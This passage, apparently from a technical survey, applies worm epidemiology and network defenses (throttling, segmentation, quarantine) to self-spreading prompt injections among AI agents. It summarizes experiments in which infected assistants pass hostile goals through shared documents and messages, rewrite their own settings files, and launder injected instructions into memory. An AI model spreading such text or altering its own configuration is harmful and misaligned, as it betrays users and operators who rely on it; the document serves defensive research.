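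This weakens the cleaning calculation for *AgentWorm*, in which an agent stops infecting others as soon as someone cleans it. An infected document keeps infecting readers after its author's assistant is clean, and it can reinfect that assistant. The thresholds of 67 to 81 percent are therefore too low wherever infected files stay in circulation. An outbreak can also resume after a quiet period, as one chain of infections did after stalling for 23 steps.

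### What the measured R depends on

Each early R is based on only 19 to 30 infected assistants. Kimi-K2.6's R of 2.1 would be about 1.4 without the one assistant that infected 19 others.

The behavior of the simulated people matters even more. The researchers fixed in advance who would share which files and when, and chose schedules under which outbreaks would neither die out at once nor easily infect everyone. Every assistant was within reach of two to six documents. An R above 1 is partly a result of that design. It shows that these models can sustain an outbreak when people share files this much, but nobody yet has data on how much people share in a real office.

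Infected assistants also sent their new documents to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack, so errors did not build up from one assistant to the next. In a version without the service, tested on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 percent of assistants ended up with both the goal and the instruction to pass it on, compared with 32 to 73 percent in the main experiments. Most of the loss occurred because infected assistants left the attack out of their documents, about a third of the time at the first step of the chain and about 65 percent of the time at the next two. The missing service cannot explain the whole gap, because the researchers also used a different model and searched less hard for an effective text.

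That search is a further reason not to treat R as a fixed property of a model. Finding a text that spread took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B assistants and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. The measured R therefore depends on how long the attacker keeps searching as well as on how well the model resists. It doesn't measure how fast harmful behavior would spread if nobody had designed it to.

### Why uniform mixing overstates speed

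In *AgentWorm*'s projection, any agent can meet any other, and contacts are new in every cycle. Its ratio of 21 for Kimi-K2.5 means that one infected agent in an otherwise clean population would infect about 21 others before someone cleaned it. But an agent with five fixed partners, one of whom infected it, can infect at most four. After a cycle or two, most of its attempts go to agents that already carry the worm. In the 30-person groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each person shared files with three to nine others, who often shared with one another too, so infected assistants kept reaching the same readers.

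In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) isolated the effect of how many neighbors an agent has. They connected six copies of grok-4.3 in three ways and planted a false answer in one copy, repeating this over 36 invented tasks. The first agent misled an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbors, 1.33 when it had four, and 1.67 when it had five. In all three arrangements, one third of the exposed neighbors adopted the error.

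The test's design produced that constant third. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and another for its neighbor's report, and the model always followed the higher score. Only two of the six agents had a source that scored lower than the report. When all six were connected, the error spread in one round to every agent that could adopt it and then stopped, with an R of 1.67. In a small team, an R above 1 in the first round therefore does not mean that the next round will be larger.

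Adding links between agents does not always increase spread. Niu and colleagues prove that if every sender divides a fixed budget of messages among its recipients, and all agents are equally susceptible, R in their model equals that budget times the chance of adoption, however many links there are. Extra links raise R only if agents use them to send extra messages, so it is more useful to count messages than connections.

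The way agents are connected can decide the outcome even in a small group. *Contagion Networks* (2026) reports that a preference weakened as it passed along a chain of three copies of one model, but strengthened when all three were connected to one another.

A contact in a laboratory may also be unusually likely to spread harmful text. Papadopoulos and colleagues paired agents for short private conversations and found that a self-spreading text passed on in 55 percent of encounters if the infected agent had stored it in its identity file, which its software adds to its instructions at every start. If the agent had stored the text in an ordinary file, the rate was 17 percent, mostly because the agent never mentioned it. An outbreak needs more than 1/p contacts per infected agent, where p is the chance of transmission per contact, so two contacts would be enough in the first case and six in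 the second.

The same researchers then built a copy of Moltbook, where the text had to travel in public posts. They searched for text that would keep spreading by persuasion alone and found none. Agents trusted posts less than private messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and infected agents' reposts were too diluted to infect others. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading texts but no evidence that any was very successful. Based on a success rate from private conversations, one would have predicted a fast outbreak on either site.

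### Populations with more than one model

A single R also assumes that all agents are alike. For a population that mixes several models, Wu and colleagues use a standard tool from epidemiology called the next-generation matrix. With a for the type of the infected agent and b for the type of the recipient, it can be written as

R = ρ(K), where K_ab = λ_ab × q_ab / γ_a

Here λ_ab is the rate at which an infected agent of type a passes material to agents of type b, q_ab is the average chance that they adopt it, and γ_a is the rate at which agents of type a recover or are isolated. Each entry K_ab is thus the number of type-b agents that one type-a agent infects. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, ρ, is the factor by which cases multiply each round once the mix of types settles.

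The average adoption rate can mislead. Suppose half the agents run model A, which adopts a harmful behavior in 40 percent of handoffs, and half run model B, which adopts it in 5 percent. Each infected agent makes four handoffs before it recovers. If the handoffs go equally to both models, R is 4 × 0.225, or 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. If three of every four handoffs go to agents with the same model, R is about 1.2. If all of them do, R is 1.6 among the model A agents. The agents and their average adoption rate are the same in all three cases. A company whose departments each use their own model could therefore have an outbreak even when its overall average seems to rule one out.

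An operator filling in this matrix for a real system would need logs of what each agent read, whether its behavior changed and how long it took to recover. A harmless tracer could supply part of the data. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a random codeword in groups of five agents, counted an agent as infected once its output contained the word, and fitted infection rates to the results of 20 trials for each network layout. A codeword shows where text travels and how often agents repeat it. But agents have no reason to refuse a meaningless word, so the operator would still need to test separately how likely they are to adopt a harmful instruction.

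## Throttling: limiting how fast an infected machine or agent can reach others

A defender can lower a worm's contact rate without knowing which machines it has infected or how it gets in. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed limiting how fast a machine can connect to machines it hasn't contacted recently. An infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine makes fewer connections, and many of them go to machines it has contacted recently. The limit should therefore slow a worm and hardly affect ordinary users. Unlike antivirus software, which tries to prevent infection, the throttle limits a worm's spread from a machine that is already infected.

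### The list, the queue and the alarm

To open most kinds of connection, a computer first sends the other machine a short request. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program that checks each of these requests as it leaves.

The program keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses. A request to an address on the list goes out at once, and so does a request to a new address if the list has room. Every other request joins a queue. Once a second, the program releases the request at the front of the queue, together with any others waiting for the same address, and that address replaces the oldest one on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the program removes the oldest address to make room for a new one. A machine can therefore connect to the five latest addresses without limit, but it can reach new ones only about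 once a second.

The program delays requests rather than discarding them, so a mistake usually makes a legitimate user wait a second or so. In ordinary use, the queue of delayed requests rarely held more than a handful, so Twycross and Williamson treated a backlog of 100 as a sign of infection. When the queue reaches that length, the program blocks all new connections from the machine.

Nimda, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, tried up to 400 new addresses a second. If the throttle releases one request a second, the queue grows by 399 a second and reaches 100 after a quarter of a second. In general, a worm that tries r new addresses a second sets off the alarm after about

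T = 100/(r − 1) seconds

and roughly T requests get out in the meantime. HP checked this with a harmless test worm that could run at different speeds. The measurements come from Twycross and Williamson and from an article they wrote with two colleagues for the trade magazine Virus Bulletin.

| New addresses tried per second | Time to alarm, by the formula | Time to alarm, measured | Requests that got out |
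|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 s | 106 s | 104 |
| 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| 20 | 5.3 s | 5.4 s | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | 1 |
| 200 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The throttle stopped the real Nimda in 0.25 seconds, after one request. HP's figures for Nimda's speed range from 120 to 400 addresses a second, and the stopping time is consistent with the highest. A version for the kind of traffic Slammer used stopped that worm in 0.02 seconds.

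The researchers then released Nimda on a network of 16 computers and repeated each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in about 20 minutes. With a throttle on every machine, it did not spread beyond the first one. Throttles on half the machines barely slowed it. With throttles on three quarters, Nimda had infected about half the network after 20 minutes and took an hour or more to reach the rest.

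In a two-month trial, three users noticed no effect from the throttle. They made about 82,000 connections through it, and 98 percent went out without delay. The longest delay was five seconds, which happened once.

### Email and instant messaging

People write to new email addresses much less often than web browsers contact new machines. The Virus Bulletin article therefore suggests a longer list for email, of about 20 recent addresses, and a much slower release rate of one new address every ten minutes.

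Instant messaging allows even tighter limits. In SC Media's *IM security*, Williamson explains that people chat with a small, slowly changing group, whose size hardly depends on how many contacts they have saved. A throttle could let each user message five listed people and about two others per day, and block messages to anyone else. A worm can't identify the listed contacts, so it will probably choose others and soon reach the limit. Infecting someone with hundreds of saved contacts also no longer gives the worm an advantage, because everyone has the same daily allowance.

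*Virus throttling for instant messaging* (2004) examined normal traffic and contact lists on a server with 710 users. It concluded that a throttle would slow and stop malicious programs spreading by instant message, and would be easy to install on the server. These messaging throttles are a closer model for agents than the original throttle. A message goes to a known recipient who will probably read it, while most of Nimda's requests went to addresses with nothing to infect.

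### Who has to install it, and where

A throttle protects other people's machines but doesn't stop the throttled computer from catching the worm, so its owner gains little unless others install throttles too. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues) estimates that a limit of one new connection a second would slow Nimda 400-fold, stretching a one-day outbreak to more than a year, but only if practically every machine had a throttle.

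A model in Jamil and Chen's *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics* shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. Suppose a fraction q of machines have throttles so strict that they pass on almost nothing. The other machines still spread the worm at full speed, so the outbreak's early growth rate falls only from β to

β(1 − q)

With throttles on three quarters of all machines, the number infected by Slammer would have doubled every 34 seconds instead of every 8.5. Slowing a worm a hundredfold requires throttles on 99 percent of machines. The unthrottled machines also infect the throttled ones, so in this model the worm still reaches every machine eventually.

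One answer is to put the limit where many machines' traffic has to pass. Cynthia Wong and colleagues, as Jamil and Chen recount, compared rate limits on individual computers, on the routers that connect organizations to the Internet, and on the backbone routers that carry traffic between networks. Limits on computers or on organizations' routers slowed a worm only in proportion to how many had them. Limits on backbone routers worked best because each one covers every machine whose traffic passes through it, whether or not the owners cooperate. Jamil and Chen object that the analysis was approximate and assumed a star-shaped network, in which all traffic passes through one hub, unlike the Internet.

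Many groups of agents communicate through a central point. Every post on a forum like Moltbook goes through the forum's servers, and a company's agents may all send messages through one service. Wong and colleagues' result may therefore apply better to agents than it did to the Internet.

A central limit is also harder for malware to switch off. By 2003, malicious programs such as Bugbear were disabling firewalls and antivirus software, and malware could do the same to a throttle on an infected machine. In *AgentWorm*'s experiments, infected agents rewrote their own settings files, so a limit stored there would offer little protection. The messaging service or the software that runs the agent's tools has to enforce the limit.

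### Slow worms and busy machines

The throttle's alarm never goes off for a worm that tries less than one new address a second. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, addressed this by counting contacts over weeks instead of seconds. Let M be the number of different addresses a machine may contact before someone has to check it for infection, and p the chance that a contact finds a vulnerable machine. An infected machine then infects at most Mp others on average, however fast or slowly the worm works. The outbreak is certain to die out if Mp is no more than 1, which means

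M ≤ 1/p

About 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to machines vulnerable to Code Red, so the limit is 11,930 contacts. Sellke and colleagues calculated that with M set at 10,000, an outbreak starting from ten machines would have a 99 percent probability of infecting fewer than 360 in total.

Few ordinary users would reach such a limit. Sellke and colleagues checked 30 days of traffic from 1,645 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. About 97 percent had contacted fewer than 100 addresses, and the busiest had contacted about 4,000. However, the calculation holds only for worms that choose addresses at random. A worm that favors nearby addresses can find victims more often, which raises p and lowers the safe limit.

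Web crawlers, network scanners, notification services and the servers that look up Internet addresses also contact many different machines quickly, even when they aren't infected. An operator can exempt them from throttling, but a worm that infects an exempt machine can then spread from it at full speed.

Later researchers tried to make the limits more selective. Zeng, Hu and colleagues argue that a single limit for a whole computer cannot both contain worms and leave room for programs that use the network heavily, so they set separate limits for each running program. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared several schemes and found that those based on DNS, the directory that turns names like example.com into numerical addresses, made substantially fewer errors. Ordinary programs usually look up a name before they connect, but a worm that guesses numerical addresses does not need to.

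Agents that read hundreds of pages for a research task or hand out work to dozens of other agents are the most like web crawlers. A strict throttle would stop them from doing their jobs, but exempting them would leave the best-connected agents free to spread harmful behavior.

### How few contacts would stop an agent outbreak

Throttles suited computers because a worm needs many attempts to find one victim. At two attempts a second, a worm gets 104 requests past HP's throttle before the alarm stops it. With Code Red's odds of finding a victim, those requests would cause 0.009 new infections on average. By contrast, an agent's message usually reaches another agent that will read it. If 104 messages reached 104 different agents, each with a 0.40 chance of becoming infected, about 42 of them would be infected.

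Sellke and colleagues' rule leads to the same difficulty. With a success rate of 0.40 per contact, 1/p is 2.5, so someone would have to check each agent after every two contacts. At Minimax-M2.5's overall rate of 0.84, they would have to check after every contact.

The population model in *AgentWorm* gives a limit per cycle of activity. An outbreak there dies out if owners clean a large enough share g of infected agents per cycle, and the same condition can be solved for the number of contacts c:

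c < g / ((1 − g) × p)

With 5 percent of infected agents cleaned per cycle and a success rate of 0.40, c has to stay below 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.40), or about 0.13.

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | Contacts allowed at success rate 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | At 0.63 (average) | At 0.84 (Minimax-M2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 10 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

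A limit of 0.13 means one contact every seven or eight cycles, about 1/38 of the five per cycle that *AgentWorm* assumed. If a cycle lasted an hour, an agent could send one message about every eight hours, and a coordinating agent would need more than three days to give ten others their tasks. Few teams of agents could do useful work under this limit, so throttling alone isn't a realistic way to bring R below 1.

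The 0.13 figure is probably too strict for agents that deal mostly with the same few partners, because the model assumes new contacts in every cycle. But HP's design would be too lenient for them, because its list of recent contacts would let an agent write to five regular partners without limit, and those are the agents it would infect first. This exemption did little harm on computers, because a worm that guesses addresses gains nothing from unlimited access to five old ones.

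Such a throttle could slow the spread from one team to the next. Suppose all six agents in a team carry a harmful behavior, and each may contact one outsider a day. At a success rate of 0.40, the team infects an average of 2.4 outsiders a day. If the six share a single new contact a day, the first outside infection comes after two and a half days on average. This delay gives someone time to notice the problem, while the team can still work together at full speed.

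### What to count

How well a limit on agents works depends on what it counts. Niu and colleagues showed that dividing a fixed budget of messages among more recipients doesn't raise R in their model, so a limit on messages can work even if there are many possible recipients. A limit on posts is weaker, because any number of agents can read one post. A forum that allowed one post every half hour would still permit each account 48 posts a day, all open to every reader.

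Limits per account or per agent also fail if new accounts and agents are easy to create. The campaign on Moltbook that reached about 5,000 posts in a minute would not have broken a half-hourly limit if each post had come from a different account. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, raise the same problem if each has its own allowance. An agent with ten sub-agents can then reach eleven times as many recipients as it could alone. Starting a sub-agent is also a contact, since the parent writes the sub-agent's instructions. A sound limit would count both the creation of sub-agents and the messages they send against the parent's allowance.

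Shared documents are harder to throttle because the reader initiates the contact. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one document infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. The document's author wrote it once, at an ordinary pace, so a limit on senders would not have detected anything unusual. The fastest part of an agent outbreak may look slow from the sender's side, because the sender saves one file and then does nothing more.

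Throttles can also limit incoming traffic. Jamil and Chen modeled a Slammer-like worm among 120,000 machines in ten equal groups, and compared throttling traffic in both directions with throttling only the traffic leaving each group. The two-way throttle worked much better, and its advantage grew as more groups used it. It almost cut the protected groups off from one another, so the worm had to spread within each group separately. But incoming worm traffic arrives from many sources and takes time to recognize. In the model, two-way throttling began only when an unhindered worm would already have infected a quarter of all machines.

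An incoming limit could cap how many documents by unfamiliar authors an agent opens in a day. This would severely hinder any agent whose job is to read widely. If one document is usually enough to infect an agent, as it was in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the limit would only delay infection.

Limiting how fast each document gains readers seems more promising. If a new document could gain only one reader every ten steps until someone had checked it, the document that infected 14 agents could have infected only about four in the same period. Most working documents have few readers, so the rule would mainly delay those that suddenly become popular. It would also delay urgent announcements, and it wouldn't stop text from spreading when agents copy it into new documents, because each new document would have its own limit.

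### What the extra time is worth

Balthrop and colleagues recommend throttling only where normal traffic differs clearly from epidemic traffic, and they present it as a way to gain time for slower defenses. Agent traffic meets that condition when an attack spreads within minutes, as *AgentWorm* could. Limiting new contacts would slow such an attack without affecting agents that write mostly to the same few recipients.

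The delay can be substantial even when R stays above 1. In *AgentWorm*'s model, with a success rate of 0.40, 5 percent of infected agents cleaned per cycle, and five contacts per cycle, one infected agent becomes a thousand in about seven cycles. With one contact per cycle, that takes about 24. The lower contact rate also reduces the share of infected agents that owners have to clean per cycle to end the outbreak, from 67 percent to 29 percent.

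The value of those extra cycles depends on what defenders can do with them. With worms, antivirus companies used the time to write and distribute signatures, the patterns their software uses to recognize a particular worm. HP's modeling suggested that throttles on 50 to 60 percent of machines could greatly reduce the impact of outbreaks when signatures followed. Among agents, a filter could block infections this way only if the text were copied word for word. When agents restate the goal in different words, the extra time helps only if people or other software use it to find the infected agents and clear their contexts and memories.

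## Segmentation: closing the paths between machines and between agents

Throttling slows an infected machine but leaves all its paths open. Segmentation closes the paths between parts of a network or of a population of agents. Quarantine begins only once someone suspects a particular machine or agent, but segmentation is in place before any infection, so it can stop even a worm as fast as Slammer without anyone having to notice it in time.

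### Firewalls and subnetworks

The usual barrier is a firewall, which *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) defines as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with different security needs. A firewall checks each packet against a list of rules. A rule can specify the packet's port, a number that identifies which program on the receiving computer the packet is for. Slammer always used port 1434, so a rule blocking that port kept the worm out without affecting web or email traffic.

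A firewall at the edge of a network does nothing about a worm that is already inside. Engineers therefore also divide an organization's network into subnetworks, groups of machines with their own ranges of addresses, and put firewalls between them. The US standards institute, NIST (2009), describes using internal firewalls to restrict access to networks that handle accounting or personnel records. Engineers can also set rules for small groups of machines or even single ones, a practice called microsegmentation. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), recommends it to federal agencies to limit how far an intruder can move between machines.

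A sealed-off subnetwork limits the size and speed of an outbreak. Suppose a firewall encloses 750 of the 75,000 machines vulnerable to Slammer. A copy inside can infect only those 750, and it finds them a hundred times more slowly, because nearly all the addresses it tries are outside the firewall. By the formula β = rN/2³², infections would double about every 17 minutes instead of every ten seconds. A worm that favors nearby addresses, as Code Red II did, would slow down much less.

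### The forgotten line at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm infected the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, even though the corporate firewall of its operator, FirstEnergy, blocked port 1434. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003), the worm infected a server at the company of a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy, then entered the corporate network through the consultant's T1 line, a dedicated data connection that bypassed the firewall. The plant's network was linked to the corporate one, and FirstEnergy put a firewall between them only after the incident.

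The worm's traffic overloaded the plant's network. In the late afternoon, operators lost a display of safety readings for almost five hours and the computer that tracks plant processes for just over six hours. The control and protection systems kept working, and the reactor contained no fuel at the time.

In February 2002, the NRC had warned plant operators about connections that bypass network protections. FirstEnergy's information technology staff handled the warning but did not pass it on to the plant's computer engineers. In a letter to the NRC, Congressman Edward Markey (2003) wrote that this was reportedly why the line had stayed in place. The engineers also didn't know about Microsoft's patch, which was six months old. FirstEnergy installed the patch and the new firewall, and began to require a record of every external connection to its internal network. The record may have been the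 most important of the three measures, because the company could only close connections it knew about.

### Separating agents, and checking that they are separate

For agents, a path is anything that lets text written by one agent enter another's context. The simplest barrier is a separate context for each task, so that a hostile web page an agent read during one job does not carry over to the next. Operators can also keep each agent's memory private. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, shares a memory entry only with explicit authorization, and never shares highly sensitive entries automatically. Operators can avoid giving several agents write access to the same folders, databases and accounts, and can limit which outside addresses an agent may contact.

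These barriers are easy to specify, but an operator may wrongly believe they are in place. Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployments from 15 public code repositories, most of which test AI agents in runs that are supposed to be independent. One of them, the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, can run each task in its own Docker container, a closed-off environment with its own files on a shared computer. But it did not give each container its own network, so Docker connected them all to the same default network.

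The researchers started a small file service in one container and tried to read from it in another. The second container received three new markers exactly. It had no copy of the file, and an attempt before the markers were sent had failed. When the researchers disabled networking in the second container, it could no longer read from the service but could still run commands. They had supplied the first container's address and used no language models, so the test shows that text could cross between the containers, but not that an agent would discover how to send or retrieve it. In a separate experiment, RogueHandoff-20, they tested what agents do with text that reaches them.

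Harbor, by contrast, creates a separate network for each session, and the same kind of request timed out there. Inspect's standard templates switch networking off. A container therefore doesn't guarantee isolation, because what it can reach depends on its network settings.

Agents can also affect each other through shared applications and files. Several browser-based tests let agents log in to the same web application with the same accounts, so a message saved there in one run could be visible in another. Separate browser sessions don't prevent this, because they share the application's database. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, repeated attempts at a task shared a workspace, and one attempt could overwrite another's files. A firewall would not stop either problem, since it has to let agents use the application and the workspace.

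Wu and colleagues recommend having one run write a fresh random marker and checking whether any other run can read it, including runs that start later. This is the agent version of FirstEnergy's list of connections, but it also tests paths that no one remembered to write down.

### Segmentation inside one agent

An agent that has to read outside text can't be walled off from it. Some designs therefore put the barrier inside the agent, between the text it reads and the decisions it makes. They label each piece of data with how far to trust it, carry the label over to anything derived from that data, and check the labels before the agent acts. The best-known example is CaMeL, from 2025, which the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes as isolating control flow from data flow.

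Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), has a similar design. It labels anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. FIDES handles the request in four steps:

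1. The planner, a language model that chooses which tools to use, receives the user's request, which counts as trusted.
2. The planner calls the email tool. Anyone could have written the emails, so the software labels their text untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarize the variable. The software stores the summary in another variable, also labeled untrusted.
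4. The planner asks to send the summary to the colleague. Before the message goes out, ordinary software checks the labels against a fixed policy. The planner chose the action and the recipient without reading the emails, so the software lets the message through.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, only the isolated model reads it, and that model can't send anything. But the email can still corrupt the summary, for example by getting the isolated model to leave it empty, and it might get the model to include a harmful instruction, which would then reach the colleague's agent. FIDES protects the agent that uses it, but protecting the next agent requires sending the untrusted label along with the message.

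Sometimes the next step depends on what a text contains. The planner can then send the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email requests a meeting, and receive only the answer. It can also open the variable and read the full text, but this makes its context untrusted, so the policy blocks most consequential actions. CaMeL is stricter. Its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

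Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected attacks, while FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. This protection also lowered the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks, from between 70 and 99 percent for the ordinary agent, depending on the setting, to between 41 and 59 percent for FIDES.

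Kolluri and colleagues reduced the need for human approval by giving the planner the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for an email instead of approving each of the ten actions the email calls for. With the model o3-mini, this planner completed 59 percent of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50 percent for FIDES. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24 percent.

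Both designs assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. If an agent treats another agent's message as if the user had sent it, the message gets a trusted label and the barrier doesn't stop it.

### Labels that survive a summary

Labels also have to last as long as the text they describe. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, and proposes attaching them to memory entries so they carry over to later sessions. Without persistent labels, an agent could save a hostile web page in its notes and treat it as its own knowledge the next day.

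Summarizing makes this more likely. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume a certain workflow. When the agent condenses its session into a memory, it may record the workflow as the user's own. In tests with Qwen2.5-14B, a small older model, such memories led to an unauthorized action in 93 percent of invented cases and 49 percent of cases adapted from AgentDojo. A filter for prompt injections changed neither figure, because the rewritten memories no longer looked like injections.

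Their remedy records each memory's source in fields that the model can't edit. A statement in memory carries no more authority than its least trusted source, and payments, password changes and other actions with outside effects require a record that the user confirmed them. Writing "user-confirmed" in the text of a memory has no effect. In the tests, no unauthorized high-risk action got through, and actions users had confirmed still worked. The protection depends on the platform labeling every source correctly.

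Outside text can also influence an agent's actions without being copied into them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an email whose wording determines which tool an agent uses next. None of the text in the tool command comes from the email, so a system that tracks copied text would miss the connection. The cautious solution is to treat everything an agent does after reading untrusted text as possibly influenced by it.

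### Keeping stored text from coming back

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) build a defense on that cautious rule. They had shown in a closed laboratory that harmful text could spread through a chain of three agents, even when the agents ran on different software. Ordinary permissions gave only partial protection. An infected agent that lacked permission to send messages couldn't infect others but stayed infected, while one that lacked permission to write files could still infect others. Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also kept the agent from doing its job.

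Permissions apply to one action at a time, and each action in the attack was legitimate by itself. The harm came from a sequence: an agent saved untrusted text, read it back later, and then did something consequential, such as messaging another agent. Zha and Wang's defense, called RTW-A, interrupts this sequence in four ways:

- It stops an agent from reading untrusted stored text back into its context while the agent can still take high-risk actions.
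- It seals the files that define an agent's identity and rules, so that the agent can't change them while it is running.
- It holds new memories in a separate store until software has checked their format, source, scope, authority and expiry date. Free-form instructions fail this check.
- It blocks high-risk actions, or requires approval for them, once an agent has read an outside document or a message from another agent. The restriction lasts until someone resets the agent's context or a check outside the model clears the text.

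Zha and Wang prove that text controlled by an attacker cannot complete the sequence under this defense, however many agents or files are involved. The proof has two cases. If an agent saved the text earlier, the software blocks a fully empowered agent from reading it back. If the text arrives from outside for the first time, the agent may read it but then can't take high-risk actions, such as sending messages to other agents or writing to shared files, so the text can't spread further.

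The guarantee depends on four conditions. The software must control every relevant read and every high-risk action, with no way around it. Labels must last between sessions and stay with a file even if someone renames it. The system must start from files verified as clean. Only something outside the language model may clear a label. The T1 line at Davis-Besse shows what happens when the first condition fails.

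Taken literally, the fourth restriction means an agent can't reply to another agent's message after reading it. Allowing replies with approval solves this, but the protection then depends on the approver's judgment. Zha and Wang report that the defense stopped all their attacks without disrupting normal work, but they tested it on only one agent framework and gave no figures for completed tasks or delays.

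The proof also covers only text that an attacker controls. If an agent working from trusted files invents a harmful shortcut on its own, the files it writes still carry a clean label, and the next agent can read them without losing any of its powers. An operator could label everything that agents write as untrusted, but agents would then need approval or a reset much more often.

### Fewer links also mean fewer second opinions

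Barriers between agents keep out corrections as well as harm, because an agent is more likely to catch a mistake when it can compare its answer with others' answers. Niu and colleagues illustrate this conflict with an imaginary network of 32 agents, each with a 65 percent chance of being right by itself. Each agent hears one independent answer from each neighbor and goes with the majority, counting its own answer. To be right 90 percent of the time, it needs 16 neighbors.

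The same links can spread a false claim. Let k be the number of neighbors each agent has, τ (tau) the average number of times an infected agent exposes each neighbor before it is corrected, and q the chance that an exposed neighbor adopts the claim. Then

R = q × τ × k

With τ at 0.12, the number of neighbors that keeps R below 1 depends on how readily agents adopt the claim.

| Chance of adoption (q) | R with 16 neighbors | Neighbors that meet both goals |
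|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 or more |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

In the last row, no network is both accurate enough and safe enough. The only solution is to change the agents, for example by making them check claims before repeating them. In simulations of the middle row, the chance of the claim reaching at least seven agents rose from 5 percent with 16 neighbors to 20 percent with 30.

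The example probably overstates the value of extra links because it assumes that every answer is independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a seventeenth copy adds little. But the error model may understate the value of links, because its agents correct themselves at a fixed rate, whatever their neighbors do. If neighbors also pointed out mistakes, more links could shorten infections and might even lower R. The numbers therefore can't show how many links a real team should have, but they do support keeping links that bring in independent evidence, such as one to a reviewer who checks the original documents, and cutting links that only repeat what an agent has already heard.

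### When the permitted channel carries meaning

Segmentation works much the same for agents as for computers when nobody needs the path. Independent test runs don't need to share a network, and closing that path in mini-SWE-agent took one setting. Paths that agents need for their work are harder to close. FirstEnergy could block port 1434 because its other traffic used other ports. Harmful requests between agents travel in the same messages as useful ones, and in the same language.

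Checking who sent a message helps less between agents than in a computer network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that agents could apply looser restrictions to material with a verified origin, such as signed documentation, because strict labels can block legitimate work. This makes sense for documents that people have reviewed, but it is riskier for messages between agents because, as Wu and colleagues note, a recognized sender may itself be infected.

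A more reliable method is to limit what a message can contain. If one team of agents can send another only one of eight listed options, each message carries three bits of information, far too little for a self-replicating text. A hostile document can still cause the wrong choice, so none of the options should be dangerous if chosen by mistake. This would suit tasks such as sorting requests or reporting whether a test passed, but not research or programming, where agents need to explain their findings to one another.

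An operator can apply Sellke and colleagues' limit of 1/p contacts to a whole team instead of a single agent where free text has to pass between teams. If each message goes to a different team and has a 0.40 chance of infecting it, an infected team may send only two messages before someone cleans it, however many agents it has. If restrictions on the receiving agents cut the chance to 0.05, it may send 20. Barriers between teams that need to exchange text therefore work much better when the receiving agents are also hard to infect.

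## Detection and automated quarantine: isolating what is already infected

Barriers between teams of agents have to leave open the paths the work requires, and harmful text can travel along those paths too. Quarantine leaves a path open until a person or program detects a possible infection, then closes the path. This can shorten the infectious period, but detection has to keep up with the spread, and false alarms must not halt ordinary work.

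### How fast a quarantine has to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues asked how well a containment system could work, whatever technology it used. They described such systems by their reaction time, containment strategy and deployment. Reaction time is how long the system takes to detect an infection, notify all participants and start blocking. Containment strategy is what the system blocks, and deployment is which networks take part.

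Two strategies for containing a worm are address blacklisting and content filtering. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from infected machines. It works even if nobody has analyzed the worm, but the list needs a new entry for every machine the worm infects. Content filtering drops any packet that contains the worm's signature, a pattern of bytes found in every copy. Someone has to find the signature first, but filters can then use it to block the worm's packets from every infected machine.

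The researchers simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making ten attempts per second to spread. At first they assumed that every machine took part in the containment. They called a strategy completely effective if, with 95 percent certainty, the worm had infected no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. To achieve this, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours.

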